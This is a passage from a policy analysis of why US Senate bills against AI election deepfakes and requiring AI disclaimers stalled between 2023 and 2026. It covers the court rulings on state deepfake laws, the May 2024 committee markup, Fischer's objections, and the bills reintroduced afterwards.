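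Czerniawski and Blackburn shared this fear and added some weaker objections. They warned that the ban might cover software that removes a candidate's wrinkles or adds an American flag behind a photograph. Neither edit seems likely to give a reasonable person a fundamentally different understanding of the candidate. They also wrote that the FEC's lawyers would decide what was deceptive, but the committee's text contains no such provision. Their argument that the FCC's quick response to the robocall made new laws unnecessary is weaker now that Kramer has refused to pay his fine.

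Klobuchar said in her opening statement at the same 2023 hearing that the bill was "Constitutionally all right". She cited "past and recent precedent" without naming a case, and pointed to the exceptions for parody and satire. According to the Senate Rules Committee's record, she wanted to ban only the most egregious fakes and require disclaimers on other AI-generated ads. The bill does contain those exceptions, but it has no test for how egregious or harmful a fake must be.

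Her position on disclaimers is stronger. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for political ads under a more lenient test than strict scrutiny. Cohn replied that the Court had approved rules about who pays for an ad, while an AI notice is about how it was made. He also warned that if nearly every ad carried a notice, the notices would mean nothing. He was criticizing an earlier bill that would have required a notice for any use of AI, and the disclaimer bill's exemption for minor edits largely answers that complaint. Czerniawski and Blackburn objected to the time the notices would take up, and four seconds is a large share of a ten-second ad.

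### Rulings on state deepfake laws

Gardner and Cleland reported in November 2026 that thirty-one states had passed election deepfake laws. The lawsuits over those laws are the best available guide to how courts would have treated the federal bills. The most detailed ruling is *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, had used AI to imitate Vice President Kamala Harris's voice in a mock campaign ad. He and other satirists challenged AB 2839, a California law against deceptive, digitally altered media about candidates and elections.

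Judge John Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes and cited the New Hampshire robocall as an example of the danger. He still struck down the state's law in August 2025 because California had not shown that fact-checking, public education and existing laws on defamation and privacy would be inadequate. His order protects only the people and companies that sued.

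The deepfake bill avoids several of the faults Mendez found in California's law. That law let anyone who received a deepfake sue, while the federal bill would let only candidates sue, a change Mendez suggested. California's law also punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but allowed flattering ones, which he considered viewpoint discrimination, and it required satirists to label their work. The federal bill treats hostile and flattering fakes alike and exempts satire without requiring a label.

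The bill has other faults. It singles out speech by its subject, gives news organizations special treatment, and does not require proof of harm. It also has no time limit, whereas California's ban ended 60 days after an election. Mendez's main reason, that the state had less restrictive options, would apply to Congress too. Other courts do not have to follow a single trial judge, but the bill would probably have faced the same test and might well have failed it.

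Part of the disclaimer bill could also fail under his reasoning. Mendez held that a compulsory label on satire must pass strict scrutiny and "would kill the joke". The disclaimer bill has no exception for satire, so a paid parody ad made with AI would need a notice. Ordinary campaign ads are closer to the ads the Supreme Court considered in *Citizens United*, so a notice on those is more likely to survive a legal challenge.

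Earlier that August, Mendez had ruled against a companion law, AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that he based this decision on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. California appealed in September 2025. The plaintiffs' answering brief of March 2026 defended the ruling on AB 2655, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the case page of the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. Cohn, who had moved to the free speech group FIRE, also supported the plaintiffs in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026).

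Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, but Congress can make exceptions to it. The deepfake bill contains none, so platforms would probably have kept their immunity, and a candidate would have had to pursue whoever posted the fake.

Minnesota's law has survived so far, but no court has decided whether it is constitutional. The law makes it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake close to an election, without the depicted person's consent, in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls also challenged this law, with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared his Harris video without its parody label. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the region refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the court's reasons. Kohls lacked standing, the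 right to bring the case, because a video labeled as parody is not a deepfake under the statute. Franson had standing, but she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for.

The ruling is somewhat reassuring for supporters of the deepfake bill, which also relies on what a reasonable person would believe. It suggests that judges can read such a test narrowly enough to exclude labeled parody. But Mendez had concluded that Kohls' videos could pass as authentic and that California's law covered them. If two courts can disagree about the same satirist's work, even under differently worded laws, people who make or share such videos cannot easily tell whether a law covers them.

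The Minnesota case has also produced little evidence on whether true speech can defeat a deepfake. The state submitted two expert declarations arguing that it cannot. The trial judge threw one out because it cited sources that ChatGPT had invented, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). The case is on hold for possible coordination with a similar suit by the social media company X. A judge rejected X's early request for a ruling in its favor, also for lack of standing, according to Weld's *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (2025).

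Gardner and Cleland wrote that Hawaii's law met a fate similar to California's in January 2026. They contrasted it with a 2019 Texas law, which is still in force but has not faced the same kind of challenge. The Texas law bans only fabricated videos made to deceive and to injure a candidate or influence the result, and only within 30 days of an election. It would not cover the robocall, which was only audio.

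Mendez suggested narrowing a deepfake law in a different way, by limiting it to provably false statements about matters such as the time, place or manner of voting. A federal law like that could have covered Kramer's message, Simon's leaflet and a faked announcement from Scanlan, whether or not AI was used. Kramer might still have argued that "save your vote" was only advice.

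## Why the bills stalled, from May 2024 to December 2026

Both bills reached the full Senate in May 2024 and got no further. The disagreement that stopped them began before the robocall, which gave supporters a new example but does not seem to have changed any opponent's mind.

### The split in September 2023

The Senate Rules Committee held its hearing on AI and elections on September 27, 2023, almost four months before the robocall. According to FedScoop's *Senate lawmakers see a need to legislate against deepfakes threatening elections*, senators disagreed mostly along party lines about what the government should do but agreed that the worst fakes called for some action. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, described a deliberate fake of a candidate that viewers could not tell from a real recording. Trevor Potter, a former FEC chairman, believed courts would let Congress restrict such fakes.

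Even Cohn, one of two witnesses the Republicans had chosen, said he would probably agree that some fakes were unacceptable. But he thought it would be "exceedingly difficult" to write a law narrow enough for courts to uphold. Neil Chilson of Utah State University, the other witness the Republicans had chosen, advised Congress to get better at understanding and responding to the problem.

### The May 2024 markup

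Two days before the markup, Klobuchar told Axios (2024) that she had talked extensively about the bills with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, and Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader. Her committee was the only one on which both men sat.

On May 15 the committee approved the deepfake bill and the disclaimer bill, each by 9 votes to 2. It approved the third bill, on voluntary AI guidelines for election offices, by 11 to 0. Members also adopted an amendment by Laphonza Butler of California that required a report on how AI was used in the 2024 elections (Silvan, Mellerio and Dowdall, 2024, *Senate Rules Committee considers elections and AI legislation*).

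Accounts of the Republican votes conflict. The law firm Akin's *Senate Rules Committee Reports Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024) says the vote on the deepfake bill was unanimous and that no other bill had Republican support. The technology news site MeriTalk and Feiner (2024), in The Verge, reported that the unanimous vote was on the guidance bill. No official roll call settles the matter directly. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024) lists all three bills as favorably reported but gives no vote count.

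Akin almost certainly swapped the two bills. The committee had nine Democrats and eight Republicans, according to the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Review of Legislative Activity During the 118th Congress* (2025). MeriTalk counted six Republicans absent, which leaves nine Democrats and two Republicans present and matches a party-line vote of 9 to 2. McConnell also published a statement opposing the deepfake bill.

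The 9-2 votes also understated the opposition. The committee's rules let absent members record their positions by proxy, but only the votes of members who are present count when it decides whether to send a bill to the Senate. McConnell and Ted Cruz of Texas were among those who opposed both bills by proxy, according to Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security* (2024). McConnell supported the guidance bill, Axios (2024) reported. Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* found no Republican on the panel who supported either of the other two bills. If all eight Republicans had attended and voted no, those bills would have passed by one vote.

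Klobuchar told the committee that the bills had "significant bipartisan support outside of this committee". The deepfake bill's Republican sponsors, Hawley, Susan Collins of Maine and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, did not sit on the Rules Committee, and neither did Murkowski, the disclaimer bill's lead Republican.

Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the panel's senior Republican, led the opposition. She said the two bills would cover speech well beyond deepfakes, and that federal campaign law had never restricted unpaid political speech in its 50 years. She preferred to leave the issue to the states, whose laws might offer a quicker way to get a fake taken down.

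Senate Republican Leader McConnell argued more broadly in *McConnell Opening Remarks At Rules Committee Markup On A.I. In Political Speech* (2024) that the bills came from "a familiar playbook where the first response is to limit political speech". He said broadcasters already took down false ads under rules that could easily be applied to deepfakes, and asked whether politicians should have "another tool to take down speech they don't like". He also objected that disclaimers had always told voters who was behind an ad and had never regulated its content.

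McConnell and Fischer were right that the deepfake bill would cover unpaid speech. But McConnell's faith in existing rules makes more sense for television ads than for Kramer's robocall, which reached people by phone without going through a broadcaster.

The bills would probably need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, as The Hill's *Election-related AI bills test bipartisan support for regulation* (2024) pointed out. Democrats and their allies held 51 seats. Even with its three Republican sponsors, the deepfake bill was six votes short, and the disclaimer bill needed eight Republicans besides Murkowski.

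Schumer backed both bills and wanted to finish them before the election. But he and three other senators did not endorse any specific election bill in the bipartisan plan for AI legislation they released the same day. He told reporters that he expected Congress to pass a good number of AI bills by the end of the year, though "not all of them".

### July 31, 2024

By the end of July, the election was less than 100 days away and the full Senate had not voted on either bill. Klobuchar tried to pass them by unanimous consent, which allows a bill to pass without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Schumer spoke first in support and mentioned the Biden robocall, according to the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

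Klobuchar began with the deepfake bill. She described a fake video in which Senator Elizabeth Warren appeared to say that Republicans should not be allowed to vote, and fake images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former White House medical adviser. She said OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce supported the bill, along with more than 40 national security experts and current and former officials.

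Fischer objected to the bill Klobuchar had called up. Her reasons are in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770* (2024). She called the bill "overly broad" and said its vague terms would discourage protected speech. She also said it reused parts of the "partisan For the People Act", without saying which. Senate Republicans had blocked that Democratic bill on voting and campaign money in 2021.

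Klobuchar replied that lawyers from both parties had helped draft the bill and that Hawley, its lead Republican, would never have supported anything radical or too broad. She then brought up the New Hampshire robocall and warned that "this is just the beginning".

Fischer overstated the bill's reach when she said it would prohibit political ads that include AI-generated audio or visuals. The committee's text covers only deceptive ones. Klobuchar did not point this out. She relied on the reputations of her Republican colleagues and never answered the complaint about vague terms.

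She then asked the Senate to pass the disclaimer bill. Her main example was a parody using an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice, which Elon Musk had shared on X the previous weekend without a label. She explained that the deepfake bill would exempt parody, but the disclaimer bill would require a notice. The example was poor because the disclaimer bill covers paid political messages, so it probably would not have applied to Musk's post.

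Klobuchar's better argument was that some states already required disclaimers, including Florida, where Republican Governor Ron DeSantis had signed the law. She said she and Fischer worked well together and hoped they could at least agree on disclaimers in the fall.

Fischer objected again. In the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024), she compared the disclaimer bill to two others that had failed. The Honest Ads Act would have extended the disclosure rules for broadcast and print political ads to online ads, and the DISCLOSE Act would have made more political groups reveal their donors. She said that both had burdened free speech and that adding a definition of AI did not fix that. She said she would welcome "a thoughtful policy proposal" on deepfakes but did not offer one.

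Klobuchar answered that witnesses from both parties had told the Rules Committee that AI threatened elections. She said that state legislatures had acted almost unanimously and that voters deserved to know whether the person on their phone was real. She hoped the Senate would try again in the fall.

Issue One, a group that campaigns for changes to election and technology law, said the failure left state and local officials to deal with the problem. It claimed the bills would have given those officials "strong federal protections", but neither bill included the protection Scanlan had requested for them.

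### The bills expire

When Klobuchar returned to the Senate floor on September 24, 2024, she said the robocall "wasn't actually created by AI" and that the voice belonged to a magician pretending to be Biden, according to the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence*. In fact, the magician, Carpenter, had used AI to make the recording. If Klobuchar had been right, neither of her bills would have applied to the call.

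She also said there had been no "serious pushback" against the deepfake bill, then complained later in the same speech that Republicans had blocked it. She did not ask for a vote again. She accepted that nothing could pass while the Senate was working on the budget, and hoped for action by the end of the year.

The disclaimer bill's last formal action was the markup on May 15, 2024, according to CongressDocket (2024), a site that tracks legislation. After the election, the Senate still had to keep the government open past December 20 and pass the annual defense bill, and it hoped to make progress on a farm bill, according to remarks in the Congressional Record (2024). The deepfake and disclaimer bills expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

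The guidance bill expired too, although nobody on the committee had voted against it. Mintz's *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024) had observed that Congress could agree on reports and voluntary guidelines even when it could not agree on rules, but this time it did not pass the guidelines either.

### New bills in 2025 and 2026

Klobuchar reintroduced the deepfake bill as S. 1213 on March 31, 2025. It went back to the Rules Committee, but Republicans now controlled the Senate and McConnell had become the committee's chair. Chairs largely decide which bills get a markup, and McConnell had opposed this one a year earlier. The bill's history lists no action after the referral.

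Representative Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 5272, on September 10, 2025. It has also stayed in committee, as an earlier House version did in 2024.

The disclaimer bill returned in 2026 as H.R. 9922, sponsored by Representative Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on August 3, lists no Senate version. It does list the AI Ads Act, a bill by Senator Adam Schiff of California to prohibit using AI to fraudulently misrepresent candidates.

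The FAIR Elections Act of 2026 comes closer to what Scanlan wanted. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon introduced it, and its cosponsors include Padilla, Hirono and Whitehouse, who all attended Scanlan's hearing. *Summary of The Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Merkley, 2026) cites the fake Biden call. The bill would ban knowingly spreading false AI-generated election content to stop someone from voting, including lies about when, where or how to vote. It would also ban deepfakes of election officials.

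That ban would fit the robocall better than the deepfake bill does, although Kramer could still have denied that he meant to stop anyone from voting. But most of the FAIR Elections Act covers other matters, including limits on how states remove people from voter rolls and a ban on the federal government checking those rolls against its own databases. Merkley's office presents it as a response to the Trump administration's "attacks" on voters, and all of its listed cosponsors are Democrats. Republicans who might support a narrow ban on lies about voting have little reason to accept the rest. A 2024 bill of the same name never got out of the Rules Committee.

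The QUIET Act, another bill in Steptoe's tracker, would require disclosures on robocalls that use AI and raise the penalties for some violations that involve AI impersonation. Its lead sponsors are Senator John Curtis of Utah, a Republican, and a Democrat in the House.

On August 3, 2026, Steptoe listed all of these bills as only introduced. No vote on any of them has been reported since, and the November midterms took place without a federal law aimed specifically at election deepfakes. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will expire.

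### Weighing the explanations

The immediate reason the bills failed in 2024 is that Fischer objected to the shortcut and Senate leaders never held a recorded vote. The deeper reasons are harder to establish.

Opposition to regulating political speech is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Fischer and McConnell both gave it as their reason, and the Republicans' witnesses had raised similar concerns before the robocall. The progress of bills on sexual deepfakes suggests that the objection was sincere and fairly specific to political speech. On July 23, 2024, eight days before Fischer's objections, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. The Congressional Record's *Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act of 2024* (2024) shows that it passed by unanimous consent, without a committee vote.

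Cruz then sponsored the Senate version of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. It makes publishing nonconsensual sexual images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice. Although Cruz had opposed both election bills, he evidently had no general objection to federal rules on deepfakes or to making platforms remove them. Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, another Republican on the Rules Committee in 2024, has since joined Klobuchar on a bill against using AI to impersonate people for fraud.

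Sexual deepfakes cause obvious personal harm to their victims, and banning such images does little to restrict political debate. Election deepfakes are often about the politicians who would write the law, so McConnell's question about giving them another tool is hard to dismiss. But Senate approval doesn't ensure that even a bill on sexual deepfakes will become law. The DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate in 2024 and died in the House. The Senate passed it again on January 13, 2026, but it was still not law by August.

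Distrust of earlier campaign bills probably strengthened the speech objections. Fischer mentioned three failed Democratic-backed bills in her two short objections. That distrust may explain why she rejected disclaimers as firmly as the ban, even though the Supreme Court has been much friendlier to disclosure rules. Her description of the Honest Ads Act as partisan was unfair, because Klobuchar had developed it with John McCain, a Republican.

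The Senate's calendar also mattered in 2024. A bill that cannot pass by unanimous consent may take days of floor time, and Schumer used that time for other business. On the day of the markup, four of the Senate's five recorded votes were on nominations. Schumer never explained publicly why he did not force a vote on the bills. He may have thought they would fall short of 60 votes, or that passing them would achieve nothing if the House did not act. The guidance bill's failure suggests that opposition was not the only obstacle. But a crowded calendar is a weak explanation for the delay in 2025 and 2026, when the committees had well over a year to consider the deepfake bill.

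The House might have opposed the bills, but this was never tested because the Senate never sent it either one. Truthdig reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had often led Republican resistance to the Biden administration's efforts against political disinformation. In January 2024, Bryan Steil, who chaired the Committee on House Administration, which is responsible for elections, mentioned the robocall as an example of AI's risks, according to the committee. His committee took no action on the House version of the deepfake bill that year. According to opening remarks from an earlier committee meeting, published by the U.S. House, the states have most of the responsibility for federal elections.

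Meanwhile, states were quickly passing their own laws. Klobuchar counted 11 states with election deepfake laws in April 2024, 18 at the end of July and 19 in September. New Hampshire's law, signed on August 2, may have been the nineteenth. Gardner and Cleland counted 31 in 2026.

Klobuchar used the growing number of state laws to show that Republicans could support such measures, while Fischer treated state action as a reason for Congress to stay out. Klobuchar's claim in April that these laws did not cover federal races was too sweeping, since Judge Mendez found that California's law applied to a parody of Harris, who was then running for president. That gives Fischer's argument some support, but state laws are poorly suited to calls or videos that cross state lines, the kind of case for which Scanlan wanted federal power. The spread of state laws may have made Congress less willing to act,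 but this is a guess, because no committee vote in 2025 or 2026 required members to explain their positions.
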